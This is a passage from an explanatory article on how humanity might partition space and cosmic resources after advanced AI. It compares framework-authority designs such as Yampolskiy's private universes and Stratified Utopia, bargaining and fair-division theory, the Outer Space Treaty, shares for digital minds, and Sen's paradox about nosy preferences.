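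Ramsahoye's framework authority is a democratic world federation, with a parliament in which AI representatives argue for each culture. Groups that dislike every existing society must have a way to found new ones. He thinks the nearest thing to this today is charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. The federation protects people's freedom to leave one zone and enter another. It also restrains cultures that try to expand, and may use non-violent intervention to dismantle a regime that traps its members. If technology makes spreading a culture easier than resisting one, he thinks the federation would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them.

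This would give the federation more control over culture than UniGov has. The federation would have to distinguish cultures that spread by manipulation from those that spread by persuasion, and it might judge Nozick's missionary utopians to be manipulative. A right to enter would also make it harder for communities to choose their members, a choice Nozick and Alexander give them. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, points out that the defenses that keep a hostile culture out also trap members inside and block moral arguments from elsewhere. He thinks a good balance depends on whether defenses can be selective, which he treats as an open question.

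### Yampolskiy's private universes

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated universe. He divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into three steps: learning each person's values, combining them in a way that everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the second step, which Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition requires, is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he would skip it. Each person would instead get an AI that shapes a universe around their own extrapolated values. Yampolskiy assumes that somebody will solve the first step.

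A user might live in the simulation as an uploaded mind, or robots might look after her biological body while a computer supplies her sensory input. The universe does not have to be fair or pleasant. She can be a king, a slave or a villain, and she can undo actions she regrets. Two people may share a universe if they agree on its values, but it will suit each of them less exactly than a private one would. Yampolskiy therefore wants them to have a "divorce" option.

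He calls this solution strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less well satisfied. That exception is broader than it sounds, because anyone with a nosy preference against cruelty will object to a universe built for cruelty.

How bad such a universe is depends on whether its other inhabitants are conscious. Yampolskiy describes them as philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing, but he gives no way to ensure that characters who pass for real people would have no experiences. If they can suffer, a villain's universe is no different from the private torture that Yudkowsky feared. Preventing it would take an authority that could inspect every universe and judge which minds inside were conscious.

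Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligent AI could serve as the operating system of the physical world, running the hardware and allocating resources among the universes. People with extreme preferences might try to hack or sabotage other people's universes, and he leaves the security of the machines to future work. He counts it as an advantage that if the AI running one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe. But a failure of the AI that runs the hardware could affect every universe. That AI might also have to decide how many shares of the resources one person gets, because Yampolskiy allows copies of a person from different points in their life to live in separate simulations.

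Yampolskiy thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they do not start to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. He also suggests letting them try other universes and watch recordings of themselves from outside, so he does not intend to confine them. But he does not explain how a user who had forgotten the outside world could ask to return to it.

### Nearby resources for everyday values and distant ones for unusual values

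*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on MacAskill's example in which ordinary people keep the Milky Way and utilitarians take the other galaxies. In the essay's terms, "mundane" values, such as raising children or partying on the weekend, need modest resources close to home, while "exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, can use matter anywhere and at any time. Exotic values include linear views, on which each further unit of resources adds as much value as the last. Most people hold values of both kinds, so one person may have a stake in several regions.

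The regions are shells around Earth. The innermost is like today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or inhabit simulations. The outermost shells may contain no people, only matter arranged to produce something that is good according to idealized values and that nobody today could understand. The author prefers this to a division by time, in which exotic values would eventually prevail on Earth and everyone living there would be converted.

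The author puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%, by multiplying estimates for four premises.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values dominate with comparable influence when the division takes place | 50% |
| The two kinds of value still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

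The author calls the multiplication naive. It is correct only if each estimate assumes the premises above it are true, and the author does not say whether the estimates do. In a reply to a reader, the author gave a range of 5–10%.

The first estimate is high because the author expects markets, bargaining, war, or a dictator who holds both kinds of values to produce roughly the same division. A reader objected that war would more likely leave one winner with everything.

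The 45% estimate matters most for a partition based on idealized values. The author reports that the part of the mind that enjoys weekend parties seems not to care how large the universe is, but admits that reflection might change that. Someone who now wants only a pleasant life near Earth might come to care about simulated minds or the distant future, and would then compete for the other galaxies. In that case, *Stratified Utopia* would sacrifice her idealized values to satisfy her present ones.

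Another criticism is that some people consider others' ideal worlds harmful. The critic wrote that one person thinks nature is a pit of suffering, while another thinks life in an environment fully managed by AI is a kind of torture. The author replied that most actual human values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same total resources can almost fully satisfy all of them. People horrified by suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they should want the distant galaxies far more than they want to change Earth. The author had no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering exist on Earth, but thought such people were rare.

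The reply shows why these people might accept a small nature reserve on Earth, but not that they would tolerate a galaxy full of wild animals. The author also gave a counterexample involving much more common values, in which extra galaxies would not help because the conflict is over one particular place, the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple there, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

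People with exotic values may not agree with one another either. In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, a reader predicted that many people would want the distant galaxies to hold happy conscious beings and would not give up most of those galaxies to arrangements of matter that feel nothing. If so, rival groups would have to divide the outer shells among themselves.

The design also needs firewalls that stop information flowing from the outer shells to the inner ones, so that ordinary life does not come to seem trivial. People near Earth would not know about the better lives available farther out. The author recognizes that this seems unjust, and proposes moving people outward when they die if they would endorse the move on reflection. Some authority would have to make that judgment for each person, since people could not request a move to a place they did not know about.

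### How much power the framework authority has

The table compares the six designs.

| Design | Who gets a zone | What the framework authority does | What no zone may do | How people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kukathas | Any group that associates freely | Keeps the peace but does not reform communities | Hold members by force | At their own cost |
| Yarvin | The shareholders of each city-state | There is none | No common rules | By moving, if the ruler lets them go |
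| Alexander | Any group that can sustain a colony | Stops wars and spillovers, collects taxes, regulates child-rearing | Invade, pollute or broadcast into other colonies, or coerce people to stay | With a free ticket, to the capital if nowhere else |
| Ramsahoye | Existing cultures and groups that found new ones | Protects movement and contains expansion | Trap members or take over other cultures | By a legal right to leave one zone and enter another |
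| Yampolskiy | Each individual | Runs the hardware and allocates resources | Sabotage other universes | By "divorce" from a shared universe, with no clear way out of a private one |
| *Stratified Utopia* | Kinds of value | Would have to maintain the firewalls, though the author does not say who would do it | Interfere with the inner shells | By moving outward, usually at death |

The more a design helps people who are unhappy in their communities, the more moral questions its framework authority has to settle for everyone. Yarvin's design requires no common values, and Kukathas's requires only toleration and a bare right to leave, so a woman whose community keeps her poor can expect little help under either. UniGov would help her, but only by overriding communities that consider leaving a grave wrong, and it would need a common standard of coercion. Private universes allow the most freedom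 inside a zone, but whoever runs the machines has power over everyone's life and must decide which minds count as people. So a partition that protects individuals as well as groups still needs common answers about who counts as a person and when someone is free to leave.

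## How shares could be set: theories of fair division and bargaining

Every design so far assumes that people already know which zone belongs to whom. A new town on Earth can buy its land from an owner, but nobody owns the other galaxies or did anything to produce them, so purchase, inheritance and work give little guidance about who should have them. Philosophers have suggested several rules for setting the initial shares. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, deals with what the holders could then gain by trading their shares, and those gains may matter as much as the shares themselves.

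### Equal shares and Dworkin's auction

The simplest rule gives everyone the same amount. Its supporters argue that people matter equally and that nobody has done anything to earn a larger share of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that the rule leaves open what "the same amount" means. If everyone gets four oranges and six apples, people who prefer apples can trade with people who prefer oranges and both will be better off, so identical bundles waste value. Bundles of equal worth avoid this, but they require a common measure of worth. Money is the usual measure, but it is hard to apply to resources such as galaxies, which have no market price.

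The rule also has to specify when shares must be equal. A "starting-gate" version equalizes them once and then lets people use them freely, which can lead to great inequality. Keeping them equal would mean repeatedly taking resources from zones that saved and giving them to zones that spent. The most common objection to strict equality is that unequal incomes could make everyone materially better off, because people produce more when they can earn more. This is a good objection for goods that people make, but it is weaker for stars, which exist whatever anyone earns, though it still applies to the work of reaching and settling them.

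A small fraction of a star may also be useless to its owner. A reader who raised this problem in a comment on the online forum post *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggested that people assign their fractions directly to large projects they support. The commenter admitted that this would give up many advantages of a market.

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defined equal worth without an outside measure. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each receive the same number of clamshells, which have no use except as money. An auctioneer names a price for everything on the island and adjusts the prices until each item has exactly one buyer. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test: nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to her own. It passes because everyone had the same number of clamshells, so anyone who preferred another bundle could have bought it.

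In an auction of space, someone who wanted a popular region near the Sun would pay for what others gave up by not having it, and someone happy with remote galaxies could buy a great many. But a group with a religious duty toward one contested place might have to spend everything on it, or lose it to a group that wanted it more. Dworkin accepted that people with expensive tastes would get less satisfaction from equal purchasing power. The envy test is also based only on how each bidder values the bundles as possessions for herself, so a division may pass the test even if she is horrified by what her neighbor does with his. And people bid according to their current values, so someone who has not yet reflected may leave the distant galaxies to others and later discover that she needed them to fulfill her idealized values.

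### First appropriation

Under an older rule, unowned things go to whoever first puts them to use. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that people come to own land by working on it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Read strictly, this proviso forbids almost any appropriation of a finite supply. No one may take the last plot, because that would leave none for others. But then no one may take the second-to-last plot either, because the only one left would be a plot no one may take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier plot, back to the first.

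Nozick therefore asked only whether others end up worse off than they would have been if the thing had stayed unowned. Under this test, a company that launched the first probes could claim a billion galaxies, because nobody else had a way to reach them and so nobody on Earth would be made poorer. Left-libertarians, who believe that people own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources, would limit the company to an equal share.

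It is also unclear how much a person acquires through a single act of work. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. And the rule rewards speed. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent.

### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

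Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids nations to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. A government that has joined the treaty therefore cannot lawfully declare a planet its territory, and most space lawyers conclude that it cannot give a company title to one either. All states may explore and use space, for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, and each must authorize and supervise what its companies do there.

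The Outer Space Treaty leaves open whether a company owns the ore it mines on an asteroid. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract. As The Space Review explains, the United States considers mining compatible with Article II as long as no state exercises territorial sovereignty, and sees no need for a comprehensive international framework. Norway and Austria put more weight on the clause about benefiting all countries. A United Nations working group on space resources includes governments on both sides. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for activity on the Moon and beyond, call for extraction to comply with the treaty, but the Stimson Center notes that China and Russia have declined to join.

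The dispute would become much more serious if people could take whole planets apart. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses material from Mercury to build solar collectors. If miners own whatever they remove, they could own all of a planet's material even though no nation may own the planet itself.

Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about whether space now belongs to everyone or to no one. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), an article that urges the political left to defend the treaty, describes space as a commons already under common ownership by law. The Council on Foreign Relations presents ownership by all as a proposal, under which countries would have to negotiate the use of space and its resources. The Council's description fits the treaty better, because the treaty creates no body that could divide anything. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources the common heritage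 of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Allocating galaxies as exclusive zones would require a new agreement, and any country can leave the current treaty on a year's notice.

### Shares that follow existing wealth or power

Some people expect cosmic shares to follow present wealth. A few defend this on the practical grounds that rich and well-armed parties can block a plan that leaves them worse off, so a plan that favors them may be the only feasible one. The question became actively disputed after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a critical LessWrong post, *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, people in the scenario's epilogue receive claims on space resources and may sell them for assets on Earth. The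 rich buy up galaxies, which turns wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over the cosmos, though even the poorest are rich by 2026 standards.

The critic objects that unequal shares would affect how long people live, not just how much luxury they enjoy. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy can be used to extend life. The owner of one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. This comparison assumes that people would want to turn every extra unit of energy into more life. The critic also thinks that people who expect their holdings to become permanent will take reckless risks beforehand and oppose any safety measure that delays their gains. One reader thought even this was too hopeful, because the rich would use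 their property to take more from everyone else.

The critic's main remedy is to forbid people to sell, mortgage or lease their shares. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. A ban would prevent a repeat, but it would also block trades that help both sides. A narrower rule might let people trade space resources only for other space resources.

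The critic's other idea is to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and assign each more distant shell later, through a competition or civic process. The first allocation would cover less than one part in 10²¹, by volume, of the region that Ord calculated we could reach, so nearly all of it would still be unassigned.

*On Owning Galaxies*, another forum post, rejects the assumption behind the dispute, that today's property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. A reply grants that they may not, but defends planning for the case where they do, since an AI might simply follow the specification its company wrote. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls it a very open question what mixture of democracy, markets and advice from wise AIs should decide how people use space.

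### Shares for groups and for moral views

A partition could instead give an equal share to each group, such as each religion or political movement. This would protect small cultures from larger ones. But a sect of a hundred people would get as much as a religion of a billion, and any group could increase its share by splitting in two over a minor point of doctrine. Someone would have to decide which differences make a separate group.

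Another approach gives shares to moral views according to how likely they are to be correct. It comes from work on how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence (degree of belief) in a theory that favors global health charities and 40% in one that favors helping future generations.

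Suppose each theory implies that a dollar does five times as much good in its preferred cause as in the other. The expected value of a dollar spent on health is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and that of a dollar spent on future generations is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. If the banker maximizes expected value, she gives all the money to health. Lloyd finds it more plausible that she should divide it 60 to 40. He treats each theory as the owner of a share equal to her credence in it, which the theory can spend or trade.

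To use this rule in a partition, a society would have to decide whose credences count. If every citizen's credences count equally, the rule gives each person an equal share, divided among the views she finds plausible. If only experts' credences count, antirealists will object that there is no moral fact for the experts to be right about.

Some things cannot be divided among several views in proportion to their shares. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant consider someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. She cannot push him 10% of the way. They suggest either a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him, or the option most likely to win such a lottery. One of the three finds the lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Groups partitioning resources would face the same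 choice over the Temple Mount. A lottery there might be acceptable in theory, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the losing side.

### What two groups gain by exchanging resources

Once people have shares, they may be able to trade for something much better. Suppose two groups are dividing near resources, such as the Milky Way, and far ones, such as all the other galaxies. Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to Group 2, and *y* its share of the far ones. Group 1 cares mainly about near resources and Group 2 about far ones, so the value each gets is:

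U₁ = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

U₂ = *x* + 100*y*

If the two groups split near and far resources evenly, each gets 50.5. If Group 1 takes everything near and Group 2 everything far, each gets 100, out of the 101 it would get by owning the universe. Compared with the even split, Group 1 gives up far resources worth 0.5 to it for near ones worth 50. Dworkin's auction would produce the same division, because with equal numbers of clamshells to bid, Group 1 would spend all of its clamshells on near resources and Group 2 would spend all of its on far ones.

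Bargaining theorists start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Here it is the even split. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. Under full specialization, that product is 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450. If Group 2 handed 1% of the far resources back, the product would fall to 49.51 × 48.5, or about 2,401.

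Nash proved that only his solution meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues set out. It leaves no way to help one party without hurting another. It treats parties in identical positions identically. It stays the same if an option that would not have won is removed. It also stays the same if one party multiplies all its values by ten, so a group cannot get more by insisting that it cares more. The drawback is that a group with far more at stake gets no extra weight either.

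Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975 because they doubted the condition about disappearing options. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. In the example, that maximum is 49.995 for each group. Specialization gives each group 49.5, about 99% of the maximum, so the two solutions agree.

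The groups reach 100 only if they negotiate over near and far resources together. If they negotiated over each separately, any gain for one group would be a loss for the other, so they would stay at 50.5. Handing out space one shell at a time creates this problem. The groups could avoid it by trading future shells in advance, if they knew what they would receive and the rules allowed it.

### How the disagreement point changes the result

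The two groups may not start equal. In the table below, Group 1 would get 50%, 90% or 99% of all resources if the talks failed.

| Group 1's share if talks fail | Values if talks fail (Group 1, Group 2) | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5, 50.5 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 90% | 90.9, 10.1 | 100, 100 | 100.1, 92.7 |
| 99% | 99.99, 1.01 | 100.5, 51.0 | 100.5, 50.8 |

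A group with a tenth of the power gets most of what it wants, because the other group gives up so little to provide it. With a hundredth of the power, it gets about half. This qualifies the Milky Way example in Forethought's essay, where a small utilitarian minority might gain every other galaxy through trade. The minority needs something to trade, and if the majority already holds the whole Milky Way and would keep it whatever happened, the utilitarians have no nearby resources to give up and must offer something else.

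People may also disagree about what the disagreement point is. For bargains between moral theories, Lloyd lists three suggestions by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt: a lottery whose winner decides everything, the worst outcome for each theory, and whatever would happen if the person making the choice did nothing.

The choice can shift the shares substantially. Suppose one view has a 60% chance of winning the lottery and another has a 40% chance. The 60% view values resources by their square root, which makes it risk-averse, while the 40% view values every unit equally. The 60% view then prefers any guaranteed share above 36% to the lottery, and the 40% view prefers any guaranteed share above 40%. The bargain therefore leaves the 60% view with between 36% and 60%. Under Lloyd's own rule, it owns 60% from the start and can refuse any offer that would be worse for it.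 For a partition, this favors settling property rights before bargaining, at least if people can agree on those rights.

### Linear views and hybrid goods

Now suppose Group 1 comes to want exactly the same resources as Group 2:

U₁ = (1 − *x*) + 100(1 − *y*)

U₂ = *x* + 100*y*

An even split still gives each group 50.5, but the two values now add up to 101 under any division, so one group can gain only what the other loses. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both keep the even split. A larger total would not remove the conflict, because both groups value the same resource linearly. Each would still get half and lose the other half.

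They could still gain from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, which serves two views at once. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom. If they split the universe evenly, each gets half of the value it could have had. If they fill it with beings that are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%. A hybrid good that serves both views equally well is better than an even split if it achieves more than half of the possible value on each.

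The compromise can be an option that neither side ranks first. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If she splits her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out, and the result has no value under either theory. Malaria nets have some value under both, so the bargain is to spend all the money on nets.

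Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrid goods will often help linear views. If each view has a very particular idea of the best use of matter, almost any other use is close to worthless to it, and a mixture will probably be worth less than half as much to it as the best use. They also suspect that similar views may gain least from trade. For example, Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

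How often this problem arises depends on how many people come to have linear preferences. Few do now, but as people get richer, they will spend more on whatever they still want more of, and this need not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more years of bliss, copies of herself, or galaxies to collect. Billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that, at the time of the bargain, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, then about one in 100 of those with linear preferences would be, and the altruists would still face many rivals for the distant galaxies.

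Groups could still trade based on other differences. An impatient group could take resources soon and leave more for a patient one later, and a cautious group could avoid galaxies that aliens might already have settled.

### When to bargain

The same people may strike very different bargains at different times. Suppose a woman values a comfortable life at 99 and all the distant galaxies together at 1, with each galaxy adding equally. While she is poor, someone who wants the galaxies can offer her a comfortable life in exchange for them, and both gain enormously. Once she is rich, she already has that life and the galaxies are all she still wants, so she has no reason to give them up for little in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about Nash bargaining, and it seems to favor an early deal.

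But Russians who sold their shares cheaply were also trading early. Poverty made the woman's deal possible, and she may regret it if she later comes, on reflection, to value galaxies more. But waiting could leave her with less to bargain with. Employers now need the work of people without savings, but Trammell and Ho warn in *Controlling the Capital After AGI* that advanced AI could leave such people unable to support themselves. A compromise would be to guarantee everyone a comfortable life and a claim on distant resources early, but let people trade their claims only after they have had time to reflect.

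### Whether abundance makes agreement easier

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that an enormous increase in wealth would make cooperation much more attractive than conflict. His reasoning depends on diminishing returns. Suppose two powers have equal wealth, and each values wealth logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. If total wealth grows by half and they share it equally, each gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If one takes everything, it gains ln 3, or about 1.10. If a failed grab would leave it with what it has now, it should try when its chance of success is better than about 37%.

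If total wealth grows a millionfold, sharing brings a gain of about 13.8 and taking everything brings about 14.5. Trying to take everything then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 95%, because most of the benefit comes from reaching the wealthy future and having the other half of the wealth adds very little.

On a linear view, everything is worth twice as much as half, however large the total, so the chance of success needed to justify trying to take everything stays close to 50% even after a millionfold increase in resources. A larger total also doesn't help people who want to be richer than their rivals, or who want a particular hill in Jerusalem. Drexler's argument depends, too, on each power believing that its rival will share. It is strongest for governments and people with ordinary wants, who could reasonably give up the chance of a larger share to avoid a war.

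### Who counts, and what happens when they multiply

Bargaining theory describes what the bargaining parties can get, but many of those affected will not be among them. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens cannot organize or strike. Any share for animals would need human trustees, who would have to decide what an animal's idealized values are or use some other measure of its good. Future people cannot bargain either, and one cannot simply reserve an equal share for everyone who will ever live, because the number of people who will live depends partly on who gets the resources.

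Digital minds could make their own claims on resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, because they might run faster, need less to live on or feel more intense pleasure. A strict total utilitarian would give such minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggested giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Total utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and humans would still be far richer than they are today. Like the Milky Way bargain, this works only while a small share can satisfy most humans.

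Digital minds could also copy themselves. Suppose two groups start at equal size and divide resources equally per head. One stays the same size, and the other doubles every year. After *n* years the growing group has 2ⁿ members for every one in the other, so it holds 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) of the resources. After ten years that is 1024/1025, and the other group's share has fallen from half to less than a tenth of a percent, though it has done nothing wrong.

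Fixed group shares would protect the group that stayed the same size but would leave later members of the growing group poor. The table gives each person's holding as a percentage of what each founder had.

| Years | Growing group's total, sharing per head | Each person's holding, sharing per head | Growing group's members, fixed group shares | Other group's members, fixed group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
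| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

After ten years of fixed shares, a member of the growing group has about a thousandth as much as a member of the other group, though she never chose to be one of a thousand copies. Dividing resources equally per person treats her as an equal, but it makes everyone poor and rewards whichever group multiplies fastest.

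*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests counting all the copies of a person as one owner. That might work on the day of the copying, but after a century of different experiences, the copies may be as distinct as siblings and hold different idealized values. The rule would also not cover people who raised large numbers of children to share their views. According to the paper, forcing children into such agreement could violate their rights. Counting only those alive on a fixed date would stop later copies from claiming shares, but people who knew the date in advance would hurry to copy themselves before it.

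A better rule might require anyone who creates a new person to give that person a minimum share out of her own. A growing group would then provide for its new members from its own resources, and nobody would start life with nothing. But some groups regard having children as a religious duty, and the framework authority would have to limit births inside their zones. It would also have to know how many minds each zone contained, which is hard to check when minds run on private computers.

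## Objections to what happens in other people's territory

Fair shares will not satisfy people with nosy preferences, who care what happens in other zones even when it does not affect their own. People have different reasons for such preferences, and a partition can deal with some of these reasons more easily than others.

### Distaste, concern for victims, and claims to one place

Some nosy preferences are mere distaste. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that its members hate even knowing that a small minority is there. A government that adds up everyone's satisfaction might conclude that it should remove the minority. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that this can follow even if the hatred is not unusually intense, because a large enough majority will always outweigh a small enough minority. A partition helps if the majority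 only wants distance, but not if it objects to the minority existing anywhere.

Other people object on behalf of victims. A vegetarian who wants the next zone to close its slaughterhouses thinks slaughter wrongs the animals, and moving the slaughterhouses a million light-years away would not help the animals.

Groups may also claim the same unique thing, such as the Temple Mount. Each side regards the site as part of its own zone, so they disagree about where the boundary should run as well as what may happen on the other side of it.

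Many moral preferences are not nosy. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc describes a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Neither wants to change what the other does, so a partition suits people like them well.

### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen proved that nosy preferences can bring individual rights into conflict with the weak Pareto principle. According to this principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome for society. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, used the case of two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries had banned as obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would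 rather read it himself than see it go unread. Econlib sets out the preferences, which give these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

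Sen's theorem covers far more than this case. Suppose a rule for ranking outcomes follows the weak Pareto principle and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each. By the theorem, any such rule produces a cycle for some set of preferences. The proof is short when the two pairs have no outcome in common. Let one zone decide between *w* and *x*, and another between *y* and *z*. The first zone ranks the outcomes *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. The first zone's right puts *w* above *x*, and the second zone's right puts *y* above *z*. Both zones prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*. So *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*.

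The theorem implies that people who use their rights may end up with one outcome when all of them would prefer another. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. The theorem does not show that rights always conflict with unanimous preferences, since there would be no cycle if Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading. It also does not show that a partition makes everyone worse off than a single common goal would.

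The conflict may also remain when people see the same act differently, for example if residents of one zone consider a ritual worship and residents of another consider it cruelty. The science blog Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's result to people who describe and understand the same events in different ways.

### Replies to Sen

Nozick replied that rights do not belong in a ranking of outcomes. When people exercise their rights, they settle some facts about the world, and society can choose only among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has read it, society has nothing left to rank. The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a series of later game-theoretic accounts of rights to this observation. The reply suits a partition, because a framework authority can protect boundaries without ranking what happens within them. It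 removes the cycle, but Prude and Lewd still get an outcome that both like less than the alternative.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed making rights conditional. In his system, a person's right lapses if, once other people's rights and everyone's shared preferences have taken effect, insisting on it would lead to something he likes no better than what he wanted to avoid. If Prude refuses the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude's right to refuse therefore lapses, and he reads the book. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes this version of rights as consistent with the Pareto principle. But under Gibbard's rule, Prude's willingness to waive his right is inferred from his preferences, and he is never asked. Chang prefers rights that people can choose to give up. Prude could then promise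 to read the book if Lewd promises not to.

Gibbard also showed that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose two zones each have the right to fly a white or a blue flag. One wants the flags to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever colors they fly, one zone will want to use its right to change its flag, so the ranking is again circular.

Dworkin and the economist John Harsanyi would instead exclude some preferences from the calculation. Dworkin objected to counting "external" preferences, which concern what other people get, and Harsanyi excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and envy. Sen himself gave a good reason to treat such preferences differently. Suppose a government can make a poor man better off either by taxing a rich man or by letting the poor man torture him for pleasure, and the gains and losses in satisfaction are the same in both cases.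 If only satisfaction counts, the two policies are equally good.

Excluding every preference about other people removes the sadist's pleasure, but it also removes the vegetarian's concern for animals and a neighbor's wish to free slaves. One reply is that the slaves' own preferences still count. This does not help animals if nobody counts their interests, and it may not help digital minds because, as Forethought's essay warns, people could design them never to complain about their servitude.

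Harsanyi's narrower exclusion would keep the concern for victims. But someone must then decide which preferences are antisocial, and a zone that practices animal sacrifice might count the vegetarian's preference as one. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* presents a related problem, a version of Sen's paradox for republican freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. It also casts doubt on the idea that limiting which preferences people may have is an easy way to avoid the paradox.

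### When outsiders may intervene

None of these replies settles when outsiders may stop what they object to. Kukathas would have outsiders tolerate nearly everything, as long as no community holds its members by force. This gives outsiders little power to do harm. An authority strong enough to impose justice on every zone could also impose a mistaken morality on all of them, whereas a zone with a mistaken morality harms only the people inside it.

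Other philosophers set a common minimum that every society must meet. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls asked liberal societies to tolerate "decent" societies that are not liberal. But he counted freedom from slavery among the basic human rights, and allowed intervention against states that violate those rights in grave cases.

The two positions differ less over torture and slavery than they seem to. People tortured by their community will usually want to leave, so an enforced right of exit would protect them. Most slavery violates the same right. The positions differ over someone who agrees to become a slave. Nozick thought a free system would let him sell himself, but a minimum could include a right of exit that nobody can sign away.

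A right of exit is useless to animals, which cannot ask to leave. A digital mind might not know that anything exists outside the computer it runs on, or its designers might have made it content to stay. Outsiders who wait for a complaint before intervening will never help such victims. They need another standard, such as whether a being suffers, and everyone would have to accept it despite disagreeing about which beings can suffer.

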